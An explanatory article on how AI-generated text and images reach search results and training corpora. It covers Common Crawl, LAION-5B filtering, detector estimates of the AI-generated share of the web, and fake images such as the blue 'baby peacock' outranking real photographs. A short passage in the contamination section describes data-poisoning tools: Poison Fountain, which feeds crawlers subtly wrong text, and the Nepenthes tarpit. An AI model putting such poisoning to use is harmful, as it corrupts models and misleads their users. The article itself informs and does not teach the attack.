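# AI-generated pages and images in search results and AI training data

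## How a web page reaches searchers and training data

For months in 2023, people on social media shared a picture of a blue-feathered "baby peacock" that, as Snopes found, came from an AI image generator. The picture is an example of generated content, meaning text or images that a generative AI model has produced or substantially rewritten. Such content now appears on ordinary public web pages. Search engines copy those pages in bulk to make them searchable, and AI developers copy them in bulk to train models. Programs do nearly all of the collecting and sorting, so whether a false picture reaches searchers or training data depends largely on what each program keeps.

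A hypothetical hobbyist publishes an article on her website about keeping peafowl. She has no photograph of a chick, so she creates a picture with an image generator, saves it as baby-peacock.jpg and puts it halfway down the page with the caption "A baby peacock". She wrote the article herself, it is mostly accurate, and she doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### The search route

No central register of web pages exists, so a search engine has to find them. Google's guide for site owners describes a program, Googlebot, that follows links from known pages to new ones and also checks lists of addresses that owners submit. This automated collection is called a crawl. Googlebot downloads the text and pictures of the peafowl article and runs the page's scripts, much as a browser would. It skips some pages, such as those whose owners forbid crawling.

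Most of the pages that survive go into the index, the stored catalogue from which a search engine draws its results. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages. During indexing, Google groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative page in each group, called the "canonical" page, to show in results. The canonical page is not necessarily the earliest, so if a dozen sites copy the peafowl article, a searcher may land on a copy that lacks any note the owner put beside the picture.

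People search for pictures with words, so a search engine has to link each picture to words. According to Google's advice on images, Google takes some of these from the page's text, including captions and image titles. The file name gives "very light clues". The alt text is more important. It is a short description in the page's code that screen readers speak aloud and that appears if the image fails to load. Google combines all this with computer vision, software that estimates from the pixels what a picture shows.

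Site owners know that alt text affects how search engines treat their sites, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of image datasets, notes that many write it to be more visible in search rather than to describe the image accurately. The file name, caption and alt text on the peafowl page all say "baby peacock", but their agreement isn't strong evidence because the same person typed all three. Computer vision is a partly independent check, though a weak one here, because the image was generated to resemble a small peacock.

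When somebody searches for "baby peacock", a program called a ranker orders the indexed items for that query. Google says that its ranking uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, and that nobody can pay for a higher place. Its guide does not mention a picture's origin as a factor, but it does not list every factor.

The searcher then sees a thumbnail, a title and a link, but not most of what the page said about where the image came from. For example, 404 Media reported that a Google search for *Coprinus comatus*, the shaggy ink cap mushroom, brought up an AI image above the results. Freepik, the stock-image site that hosted the image, had clearly labelled it "AI-generated", but Google's snippet presented it as real.

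Readers see less of a source when they use an answer engine, a chatbot or search feature that retrieves web pages and writes one answer citing them. The software gives the question and the retrieved text to a language model, which writes the answer. Readers see this answer instead of a list of competing pages. It usually shows only a link to each source, so readers have to follow the link to find the author and date.

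### The training route

A page can enter training data through the same download that search uses. OpenAI runs one crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, and another for training, GPTBot, and a site owner can admit one and block the other. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also have their own crawlers. Almost everyone else who discloses their training data relies on Common Crawl, a public archive run by a small Californian nonprofit, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

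Common Crawl is far smaller than Google's index. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched in two weeks. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample of the web that generally includes a random subset of a site. The peafowl article may therefore be missing from one month's archive and appear in the next.

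Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes three versions of each crawl. WARC files hold the raw response from each site, including the page's full code, its address and the time of the visit. WAT files hold metadata and links. WET files hold only plain text, under a short header with the address and date. In August 2026 the compressed WARC files took up 84.78 tebibytes and the WET files 5.84, about 7% as much. A developer who starts from the WET files doesn't get the page's layout, links or hidden tags, including any tag that marked the page as AI-made.

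The picture itself is usually in none of the three. The engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote on Common Crawl's mailing list that the crawler "tries hard to avoid fetching any images" (reply to John, 2023, *Get the links to all files of a certain type*). It keeps links to them instead, so the article's text and its picture are handled separately from this point on.

A crawled page's text enters a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters that turns a raw crawl into a training corpus, the collection a model trains on. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 23.2 billion with filters for language, exact duplicates, spam, and text quality and safety, then removed near-duplicates. None of those filters checks who or what wrote a document, or whether it is correct.

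Provenance is the record of where a page or image came from, who or what made it and how it has changed since. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the provenance of language model training data "complex, layered, and opaque". One reason is that corpus builders often keep the text but drop the web address, which also discards the country, region and outlet that the address encodes, as *MAPLE* (2026) points out. In that study's experiments on news text, keeping such metadata during training helped modestly but consistently. Training then removes most of the provenance that remains, because it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and none of these is reserved for recording a source's name.

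For pictures, the best-documented example is LAION-5B, a public corpus of image-text pairs from 2022, parts of which served to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, took image links with alt text from Common Crawl's WAT files, downloaded the images and scored each pair with CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

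cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The LAION-5B team scored 50 billion pairs of images and text from the web by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, which approaches 1 as the two embeddings point in the same direction. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed around 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion.

For each remaining pair, the dataset lists an identifier, the image's address, the alt text, height and width, the cosine score, and automatic scores for explicit content and watermarks. It has no field for who or what made the image. It also leaves out the visible caption, the surrounding article and any notice beside the image, because the alt text is the only text taken from the page. The cosine score measures how well the alt text matches the image, not whether the image is accurate. A picture of a bright blue bird with the alt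 text "baby peacock" might score higher than a photograph of a real peacock chick, which is brown.

### Learned or looked up

When someone asks a chatbot what a baby peacock looks like, the answer may come from what the model learned in training or from pages that the software around the model looked up and passed to it.

When a model repeats an error from a page it looked up, the error can usually be traced to that page. One bad page can cause such an error even when the model had learned the right answer, because the model is writing from text it has just received. These errors are comparatively easy to fix. 404 Media reported that Google's first result for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks at Tiananmen Square, was an AI-generated selfie. Google removed the image from the search feature that showed it, without having to retrain a model.

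When a model learns an error from a web page, the error is stored in weights that many documents shaped together. The model repeats it in fluent sentences with no citation, and removing the page from the web does not correct the model. Developers can clean the training data for the next model. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts that after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in LAION-5B, the organisation behind the dataset released a revised version of about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. The revision did not change models already trained on the original.

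Removing something from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, is harder. *OriginBlame* (2026) tested whether exact records of which training text came from which author would help. The records identified passages the model had memorized, but the material could still be extracted after the unlearning attempt, apparently because the model had absorbed the knowledge from beyond those records. The result shows why deleting the right documents may not be enough, but it comes from a single run with one model, one corpus and three authors, so it is thin evidence about unlearning in general.

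What a model learns in training also goes out of date. The corpus that Li and colleagues described in July 2026 draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024, so a model trained on it alone would contain nothing about a 2026 hoax or its correction. An answer looked up online can include both once a crawler returns.

### Contamination, poisoning and error

The peafowl page puts a false picture into an index and perhaps into a corpus, though its owner meant no harm. This is an example of contamination, which is the presence of generated or false content in an index, database or corpus, whether or not anyone intended it. Data poisoning is a narrower term for placing content where crawlers will collect it, with the aim of changing what a model learns. Whether the same picture also counts as poisoning depends on who posted it and why, which may be impossible to tell from the file.

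Some tools are close to the boundary between poisoning and contamination. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several that opponents of AI discuss and use. Poison Fountain is clearly poisoning, because it serves crawlers text and code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. Nepenthes is a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-made pages to waste their time and bandwidth. Its operators act on purpose, but their target is the crawler. When one Nepenthes page turned up in FineWeb, a public training corpus, that was contamination, unless the operator also hoped to spoil a model, as some may. Intent matters because a poisoner can study the filters and try again, while an accidental error stays as it is.

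Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated do not measure how much of it is false, because plenty of generated text is accurate and people publish falsehoods too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts text as AI-generated if a language model generated or revised it, whether or not it is accurate. That definition would include a hair salon's correct opening hours if a chatbot had tidied up the wording, but not a human-written page repeating the myth that lemmings leap off cliffs in mass suicide.

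The two properties are more closely linked in images. A generated image can show a bird's plumage accurately and still mislead anyone who takes it for a photograph of a real bird. The same image would not mislead readers on a page about how image generators work.

### When output becomes input

The two routes connect when someone publishes a model's output. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures that LAION had found through Common Crawl. Suppose the hobbyist made her picture of the chick with a similar generator. A blogger finds it in image search and copies it to illustrate another article, and a later crawl collects the links to both copies with their alt text. The next image corpus may then include the picture twice as an example of a baby peacock, and a generator trained on that corpus becomes slightly more likely to draw baby peacocks blue.

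Generated text can return to training data in the same way. Visokay and colleagues argue that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones, because the crawlable web is a main input for training. The worry is that many rounds of this could cause model collapse, the loss of quality and diversity in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

A shorter loop involves no training. An answer engine writes a summary from three web pages, a site publishes the summary, a search engine indexes it, and the next answer cites it as a fourth source. This can happen as soon as the crawler revisits the site, whereas the training loop requires a new corpus and a new model. Often a person chooses what goes onto the page. An editor may reject the picture of the blue chick, or may choose it because it is prettier than the picture of the brown one. The republished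 picture has a new address, a later date and perhaps a new caption, and the crawl archive has no field that links it to the generator that made it.

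## How much of the web is AI-generated

Crawl archives do not record who or what wrote a page, so researchers have to judge from the text. They run a sample of pages through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote each one. Recent estimates of the AI-generated share range from 10% to about 50%. They differ mostly because researchers counted different pages, but detectors also make mistakes, and even a small error rate can change an estimate substantially.

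### From flagged pages to a true share

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of generated pages that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly passes. The flagged pages in a sample are a mixture of generated pages that the detector caught and human-written pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

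Solving this for the true share gives a standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 10% of pages and has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99. The true share of AI-generated pages is 0.09 / 0.49, or about 18%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 184 are AI-generated. The detector correctly flags 92 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 816 human-written pages, for a total of 100.

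When generated pages are rare, the estimated share depends heavily on the detector's specificity. In this example, the true share would be 11% if the specificity were 0.95 and zero if it were 0.90, because false positives alone could then account for every flag.

Specificity is the easier of the two to measure, because very few web pages contained text from language models before 2022, so nearly every flag on an older page is a mistake. Visokay and colleagues used 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 to test an open detector from the company Pangram. They had set the detector to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test set. On real web pages from those years, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in their sample and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. A corpus builder who used it as a filter would discard those pages. The mistakes clustered within sites, which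 suggests that page templates caused them. The team also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

Measuring sensitivity requires texts known to be AI-generated, and the ones in test sets may not resemble the ones on the web. The open detector caught 72% of the generated texts in RAID, a large English test set, but only 36% in a test set covering other languages. It did almost perfectly on texts from the collection it had trained on. Visokay and colleagues left those results out because including them would have made the detector look too sensitive and lowered the estimated share of generated pages by about a fifth.

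### The whole web

Visokay and colleagues then estimated the share of AI-generated pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked sites by PageRank, which is high for sites that many other well-linked sites link to. They sampled 5.1 million pages, drawing separately from six tiers of this ranking to get enough pages from the few very well-linked sites. They ran the open Pangram detector on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, on pages containing English. They then used a statistical model to estimate the detectors' error rates and the true share together, and to weight the results to match the make-up of each crawl.

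The estimated share for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% (under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true share is in this range). The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it is calculated as if the model's assumptions were true. Visokay and colleagues tried 16 other versions of the model, and most gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version in which the detectors' accuracy never changed after 2021 gave 27.7%, but it fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let specificity drift gradually over time and got final figures between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data could not distinguish that model from the main one, because a rise in flags can mean either more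 generated text or more mistakes on recent human writing. The estimate also depends mainly on one detector, since Binoculars performed close to chance on web pages. Roughly a quarter is the best single figure, but the true one could be noticeably lower.

A second study of the whole web produced a much lower estimate. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed random samples of 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship.

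### Why one study found 10% and the other 24%

The two studies used the same archive, the same open Pangram detector and crawls only a month apart. Both counted old and new pages together, so the age of the pages does not explain the gap.

The gap is wider when only English pages are compared. Pew's sample was all English, and Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages, or about 28% if their bilingual pages also count as English. The estimates to reconcile are therefore 10% and roughly 30%.

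Error correction explains little of the difference. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged, 10%, without correcting it. Pew Research Center notes that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99%. At that specificity, the formula gives a corrected share of about 13% with the 72% sensitivity measured on RAID, and slightly less than 10% with a sensitivity of 95%.

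Which pages are counted matters much more. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, then counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. Only 58% of captured pages passed. Pew used all the body text on a page and mentions no minimum length, so a page with a login form and two lines of text would stay in the total and probably count as human-written. If none of the pages Visokay and colleagues excluded contained generated text, 32.8% of the eligible pages would be about 19% of all captured pages.

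In a similar comparison, Visokay and colleagues calculated that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English-language captures if they did not extract the main text first. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they wrote that the range "brackets" it, so 3 to 9 points remain unexplained.

The threshold may account for some of the remainder. The detector scores each page from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated), and researchers choose the score at which a page is flagged. Pew chose 0.2 to match the results of Pangram's commercial product. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold to produce 1% false alarms on test texts. On English pages from before 2022, their set-up flagged about 3% once the six tiers are weighted by size, against about 1% in Pew's early samples, so it evidently flagged pages more readily. Pew's use of the full text could also have lowered scores by mixing generated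 articles with older menus and footers. Neither study tested these two explanations separately.

Both approaches are better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. Pew compared the open detector with a commercial one, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well the detectors match, because most pages were human-written and two detectors that flagged almost nothing would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

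### Where the generated pages are

AI-generated text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated that the AI-generated share was 27.5% in the least linked tier, which contains nine in ten sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. In the most linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, the estimate was 11.6%. The two lowest tiers held 70.5% of pages and accounted for 78.8% of the growth since 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of web address did not explain the pattern.

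A count of pages is therefore a poor guide to what people read. Someone who mostly follows links from well-known sites would see generated text less often than the overall 24% suggests. Neither study measured how often search engines or answer engines show AI-generated pages.

The estimates were 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for pages with English and another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. The last figure is the least certain because it relies on a single detector that misses most generated text in languages other than English. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across reasonable versions of the model, but the estimate for English-only pages was always higher.

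Both studies found that AI-generated text was most common on .com sites, followed by .org, .edu and .gov. Visokay and colleagues estimated 29.5%, 14.6%, 6.1% and 5.8%, respectively. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found 9.4%, 4.6%, 1.0% and 0.8%. Their .gov figure amounts to about five of 669 pages, some of which may be false alarms, so they found little evidence of generated text on American government sites.

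### New pages

The AI-generated share is higher among recent pages, since pages from before ChatGPT are almost all human-written. Of the pages in Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. But only 10% to 15% of pages in each sample have a date in their code, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset of the web. News articles and blog posts usually have dates, while shop pages often don't.

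Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled addresses from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the earliest saved copy of each page and kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified roughly 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

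The team did not correct for detector error. In their own tests, the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they used only 20 generated and 20 human-written texts for each length range, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Visokay and colleagues describe the sample as one address per host, so a dog-walking service would count as much as a national newspaper. That probably raises the estimate, because generated text is common on small sites.

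The two 35% figures measure different things, so the match, which Pew presents as broadly in line, is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure covers everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026, including the early months when few people were publishing generated text. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues covers only sites that were new in 2025.

The highest estimate is in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by Graphite, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes as a digital marketing agency. Graphite's researchers took 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, all with a publication date and at least 100 words, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. With two of the detectors, they counted an article as AI-generated if the detector judged most of it to be AI-written or AI-assisted, and with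 the third, if the detector labelled it AI or mixed. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

Graphite measured average false positive and false negative rates below 2%, and correcting for errors that small barely changes an estimate of 50%. But it tested only generated articles that came straight from chatbots, not ones that a person had edited afterwards. Graphite suggests that growth stopped because publishers found that generated articles do badly in search. It advises companies on search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation.

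| Study | Pages counted | Latest estimate | Corrected for detector error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough main text, any language | 24% (August 2026) | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10% (July 2026) | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% (July 2026) | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages on newly published sites | 35% (mid-2025) | No |
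| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | 50% (early 2026) | No, but measured errors were small |

The plateau that Graphite found is hard to reconcile with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found. After the generated share of new pages levels off, the share in the whole archive can keep rising as new pages replace old ones, but the rise should slow down. For example, if a fifth of the archive turned over every year and half of the new pages were generated, the archive's share would grow by 10 points a year at the start, but by only about 5 points a year once it reached 24%. The growth may have sped up because generated text is still spreading among pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product pages and company home pages. Site owners may also be using chatbots to rewrite old pages, or the detector's accuracy may have changed.

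All four studies used a detector from Pangram, which also gave free access or research support to three of them. The two academic teams report that it had no influence on their work. Relying on one company's detector is less of a weakness because other evidence points the same way. Graphite found a similar trend with its other two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks. Bestvater and colleagues also counted stylistic features common in chatbot text, which requires no detector. Between early 2023 and early 2026, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and words from a list that includes "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 11.9 to 26.0. People can pick up these habits from chatbots, so the counts don't measure the share of pages that are generated, but they support the upward trend.

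These estimates are all well below some earlier predictions. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

### What else changed as the share rose

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI-generated text affects the web. For each month, they calculated their sample's average AI score and a measure related to each belief, such as the proportion of pages with a positive tone. They then compared how closely each measure followed the AI score from month to month. They also surveyed 853 US adults about the same beliefs, with about 300 answering each question.

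| Belief | Measure | Correlation with AI score | p-value | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| False information is more frequent | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
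| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Texts are longer but say less | How much the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Only the first two results have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The published survey shares for agreement, disagreement and neutrality on false information add up to 110%, so they contain a misprint. Even if the 75.1% reported for agreement is ten points too high, a majority still agreed.

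Monthly correlations don't show that one trend caused another. The AI share climbed fairly steadily, so anything else that climbed steadily would correlate with it, including a gradual change in the kinds of site the Internet Archive collects. The method also has little power to detect weak effects, because with 33 monthly samples a correlation has to reach roughly a third to count as significant. The correlation for style fell short of that.

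Pages that an AI detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34 for other pages. They were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning, although both similarity scores were low (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means that two texts match). Some of these differences may reflect the kinds of sites that use chatbots. For example, a dog-walking service's home page is likely to be cheerful and to resemble those of other dog-walking services, whoever writes it.

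The result on accuracy conflicts most with public opinion, and it is also one of the weakest. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online checked them against reliable sources. Each person checked claims from five pages, with some overlap, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. A sample this small could reveal only a large increase in errors. The result is some evidence against a dramatic fall in accuracy, but it does not show that generated pages are as accurate as human-written ones.

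Survey respondents also reported on something slightly different, which was whether they were *encountering* false information more often. People encounter pages through search results and social media feeds, not by random sampling from an archive, so respondents could be right about their own experience even if the average page is no less accurate than before. Attitudes also seem to have influenced their answers. Among those who took a side, 88% of infrequent AI users agreed with the negative statements, compared with 76% of regular users.

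### Images

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for images across the web. Dolezal and colleagues, who studied only text, wrote in April 2026 that such studies are "urgently needed" for other kinds of content. One obstacle is that Common Crawl contains so few images that researchers would have to download millions of files separately, and some would no longer be available.

The existing measurements each cover one or two platforms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. AI-generated imagery appeared in about 25% of the top 30 results on TikTok and about 4.9% of the results on Instagram. More than 80% of this imagery looked like photography. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that 16.2% of the 15.2 million works posted on the art-sharing site Pixiv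 between January 2022 and early January 2024 carried an AI tag. That count excludes any AI-generated work without a tag.

The largest share comes from Adobe Stock, a stock-image library. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported that the blogger Robert Kneschke had counted more than 300 million AI images there in May 2025. Photographers had taken about 20 years to upload that many photographs. However, the count doesn't measure how often people use the images. One generated picture might appear on a thousand web pages and another on none.

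## How fake images displace real ones in image search

An image of a blue "baby peacock" with large, doll-like eyes was labeled as AI-generated in Adobe Stock's library. In April 2023 an X user posted it simply as "A baby peacock", and Snopes also found it on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram, LinkedIn, YouTube, Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. It attracted thousands of comments praising the bird's beauty, according to the RSPB's *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*.

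Real peacock chicks are mottled brown, with ordinary eyes and feet. The bird in the picture had deformed toes, a common flaw in AI images at the time. These clues are little help to someone searching for a picture to find out what a peacock chick looks like.

In September 2024, a social media user posted an AI-generated video of a baby peacock as if it were real, although its creator had clearly marked it as AI. The bird ended up in Google's image results. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* reports this and describes a screenshot that an X user shared in early October, showing fifteen Google results for "baby peacock". Four were real and eleven were AI-generated.

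PetaPixel repeated the search and also got several AI images. Carpineti (2024), in *AI-Generated Images In Search*, did too, and also found an AI-generated stock image near the top of Bing's results, so the problem was not limited to Google. Both noticed that some of the fakes on Google came from articles debunking them. A count of AI images therefore slightly overstates how many results would mislead a searcher, at least one who clicks through to the article.

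### Why the fake could outrank the chick

Google does not appear to have explained these results. The best-documented factor is the text around a picture. In 2020, before image generators were widely used, people searching Google for "Jewish baby stroller" found antisemitic memes that showed small mobile ovens. A Google spokesperson said that image search tends to pick images by their accompanying text (Kerstein 2020, *Google Pledges to Return ‘More Helpful’ Results*). People who shared the blue chick captioned it "baby peacock", which is what a curious searcher would type. Bird keepers often write "peachick" instead, so some pages with real photographs may match the query less closely.

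The stroller search also looks like a data void, a query with so little genuine material that a few pages can dominate the results. There is no specifically Jewish kind of stroller, so shops had little reason to use the phrase. "Baby peacock" may be a milder case. Many people have photographed peacock chicks, though probably far fewer than have photographed kittens. Nobody has published a count of the real photographs that Google had available.

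Google's computer vision might not have caught the mistake. *What Google sees in an image*, a November 2026 analysis by the search consultancy Resoneo, examined the labels that Google's vision models had attached to 67,499 images made with Gemini, Google's AI model. Each image had 100 labels with confidence scores from 0 to 1. A generated picture of hiking boots in the snow scored 0.99 for "Footwear", 0.98 for "Snow" and 0.95 for "Photograph". A picture of a blue chick could likewise score well for "bird" and "peacock".

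The picture's appeal probably also helped it rank higher. People share pictures of pretty birds more readily than pictures of brown ones, and each site that reposts the picture gives the search engine another copy to index, usually with the same caption. The thousands of comments show that people liked the picture, but nobody has shown how much the copying raised its rank.

Debunking articles may have the same effect. Fact-checkers have to name the image they are checking and usually show it, so a page debunking the blue chick contains both the picture and the words "baby peacock". The page may also be on a well-linked site that search engines treat as reliable. Google's results did include such pages, but it is only a guess that they also raised the ranking of copies of the picture on other sites.

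### Stock libraries as a source

Stock libraries supply fake images that already have captions. Contributors want buyers to find their pictures, so they have good reason to title them with words people search for. PetaPixel reports that, by Robert Kneschke's count, AI images grew from 2.5% of Adobe Stock in May 2023 to almost half two years later. Adobe disputes the percentage but did not give PetaPixel another figure. In early 2025 Adobe was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month, and that May it introduced upload limits based partly on a contributor's sales and past acceptance rate.

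An AI label on an image library's site protects only people who visit that site. Google's snippet for the shaggy ink cap mushroom (*Coprinus comatus*) used a picture from Freepik, which had correctly labeled it as AI-generated but given it the wrong species name. The searcher saw the species name but not the AI label. 404 Media's *Google Serving AI-Generated Images of Mushrooms Could Have 'Devastating Consequences'* reports that the mushroom in the picture looked nothing like the real species.

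### Mushrooms, Tank Man, Bosch and a singer

Google has also put AI images first for searches that have little in common with "baby peacock".

| Search | AI image that came first | Where Google found it | Sign of its origin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coprinus comatus* | A mushroom unlike the real species | Freepik | Label on the image and in its description |
| Tank man | A selfie of the Tiananmen Square protester | A Reddit forum for the image generator Midjourney | The forum's subject |
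| Hieronymus Bosch | An imitation of *The Garden of Earthly Delights* | An AI-written blog article | A disclaimer elsewhere on the site |
| Israel Kamakawiwoʻole | A man smiling on a beach | The same Reddit forum | The forum's subject |

The fake mushroom image is the most dangerous of these. Foragers compare what they find with reference pictures, and someone relying on a false one could take home a poisonous species. The moderator of a Reddit forum on fungi, who knew what the species looks like, spotted the error. A beginner, who would be more likely to need the picture, would be less likely to notice.

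The AI-generated Tank Man selfie misrepresents a historical event. Anyone who knows the famous photograph would spot the fake at once, but a student learning about the event for the first time might not. 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square “Tank Man” Is AI Generated Selfie* (2023) traced the image to a six-month-old Reddit thread and found no sign of deliberate misinformation. The thread was in a forum for AI art, where members would have understood that the image was generated.

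A fake can come first in search results even when real images are abundant. Bosch painted *The Garden of Earthly Delights* more than 500 years ago, and it is one of the most famous paintings in the world. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* reports that the results for his name included parts of the real painting, but the first and largest picture was an AI version with similar colours and composition. It came from an Italian blog article that read like a chatbot's summary of Wikipedia.

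Larsen, in *Fake AI images are showing up in Google search*, suggested that Google favours recent material and that few people were publishing new pages about Kamakawiwoʻole, a Hawaiian singer who died in 1997. Recency could also explain the Bosch result, since a blog article from the 2020s is newer than most museum pages. Neither case tests the idea, though, because nobody outside Google could see why its software ranked those pages higher.

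The images also appeared in different parts of Google. The fake peacock chicks were in a grid of image results, where a searcher could compare them with real ones. The mushroom was in a snippet above the results, and the selfie was in a knowledge panel, a box that summarizes a topic. A mistake does more harm in a snippet or knowledge panel because Google's software has already chosen a picture to represent the subject.

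Google removed the Tank Man selfie from its knowledge panels after 404 Media asked about it and published the story. Google said its policies for that feature do not allow inaccurate content on public interest topics. It removed the Bosch imitation from search results overnight, after a user pointed it out on Twitter and 404 Media confirmed it. In both cases a spokesperson said that Google's systems might not always select the best images, "AI-generated or not". Google's response to the mushroom and singer images is less well documented, and Larsen's article mentions none. PetaPixel and Carpineti do not report that Google removed the peacock images, although Google had said it would begin telling searchers when an image's metadata marks it as AI-made.

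### How common the problem is

These stories show that the errors happened, but they are little evidence of how often, because people post screenshots of absurd results and rarely of fine ones. Results also vary by searcher and by day. Google removes fakes after they get publicity, so the best-known ones are the most likely to be gone, while fakes that nobody has complained about may still be there.

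In a systematic audit, researchers would choose searches in advance, repeat them in several places and check where each picture came from. The nearest example is *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, which covered 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. Accounts that specialize in mass-producing AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI imagery in TikTok's results, but only a little over 15% of it on Instagram. On TikTok, a few prolific accounts may therefore matter more than a single attractive picture that thousands of people copy. The researchers collected data for only a few days and chose prominent topics such as #trump and #health. There seems to be no comparable audit of Google Images.

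There is also little evidence of what the "baby peacock" search returns now. The search engine DuckDuckGo used it to demonstrate an optional filter for AI images in July 2025, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo now allows you to filter out AI images in search results*. BGR's *How To Hide AI Images From Online Searches With DuckDuckGo* repeated the demonstration successfully. The fakes were presumably still appearing on DuckDuckGo without the filter, since the company chose that search as its example. The last published check of the same search on Google seems to be from October 2024.

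### Rankers that prefer generated images

Experiments don't rely on selected screenshots, and they can test for source bias, a ranker's tendency to place generated items above human-made items of equal relevance. Researchers had reported this bias for text before *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in images.

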